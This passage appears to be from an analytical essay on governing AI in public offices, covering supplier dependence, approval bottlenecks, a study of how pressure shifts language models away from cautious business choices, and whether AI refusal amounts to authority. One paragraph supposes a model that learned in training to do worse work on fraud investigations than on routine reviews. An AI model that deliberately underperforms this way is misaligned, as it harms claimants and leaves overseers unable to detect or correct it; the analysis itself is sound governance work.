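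Wei and Shu propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts. The models would analyse data and suggest options, while state-controlled software would route tasks, apply the rules, keep logs and require an authorised person to approve any consequential action. They would test a purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

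That test would suit a benefits office as well as an army. The rest of the design is harder to assess because the paper is conceptual, includes no trials and omits the internal methods as trade secrets. A state may also have to hire a contractor to build the controlling software, and would then depend on that contractor instead. Requiring approval for every action is the same arrangement as the approval contract. If a system proposes 300 actions in an hour and one officer must approve them all, the officer has 12 seconds for each and therefore little real authority, even though the state has formally kept it.

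Replacing a model can also change the advice. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave four language models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing or stop to find the source. Park first presented each dilemma neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and ran each version 50 times.

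| Model | How often pressure reversed a model's initial preference for the cautious option |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% |

Alignment training, the stage at which a developer steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty, made Llama much harder to influence. In a separate ranking task, the training reduced the share of runs in which Llama put shareholders' interests first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share for customers from 8% to 42%.

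These models are small and no longer current, and the added pressure always favoured the less cautious choice. A public buyer may be glad that a model doesn't abandon food safety because of one sentence about shareholders. The experiment suggests that two models behind the same thresholds, logs and approval rules can recommend different things, though it doesn't show that a model would resist a lawful instruction from a benefits office. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the organisation delegates judgement to a model whose limits another firm controls. An "any lawful use" term doesn't change this, since it governs what the state may ask for, not what the model recommends. An office that replaces its model should therefore run the same 200 old claims through both versions and read the ones where the recommendations differ.

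### Whether withholding action is a form of authority

A system that abstains, hands over a case or refuses a task keeps something from happening, much as a veto does. This does not necessarily mean that the contract has given the system authority over officials.

A requirement that a system halt or refuse usually only gives the system a limit to apply. A cash machine that declines a withdrawal above the daily maximum has no authority over the customer, because the bank chose the maximum and can change it. Likewise, when a benefits system holds back a claim at 85% confidence, it applies a threshold that the benefits office chose, and a reviewer then decides the claim. If the restriction comes from the supplier's usage policy, the supplier has authority over it, within the terms of the contract.

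*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead treats AI as an actor within an organisation, and has the organisation continuously adjust the AI's delegated authority as evidence about its performance comes in. A benefits office could do this by lowering the threshold after a month with few errors and raising it after a bad one. This may be a good way to run the system, but "authority" is too strong a word. A person with delegated authority can explain a decision to a tribunal and lose their job for abusing that authority. Software can't be held accountable in this way, so the official who approved the adjustment rule should be.

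*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how a system's outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, even though the system doesn't hold authority as a person in a role does. One office may treat a recommendation as open to question, while another treats the same recommendation as a default that staff must justify overriding. The second office has given the recommendation more authority, which its managers can withdraw.

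A system can also gain authority without any rule. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that people may start to defer to a system because it seems more competent than they are. If reviewers stop questioning a system's denials after a year of good results, it has gained authority that no manager granted. The hardest case is a restriction that nobody chose, such as when a model has learned in training to do worse work on fraud investigations than on routine reviews. This tendency gives the model power to limit those investigations. The office can't withdraw that power by changing a rule, because it first has to discover the tendency.

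Even a limit that the office chose deliberately can affect the outcome of claims. The system has only passed the decision on if a reviewer receives an uncertain claim within the hour. But if the claim sits in a folder until the applicant has missed two rent payments, holding it back has had the same effect as a denial. The office is responsible for that because it decided how many reviewers to employ and what happens to a claim that none of them picks up.
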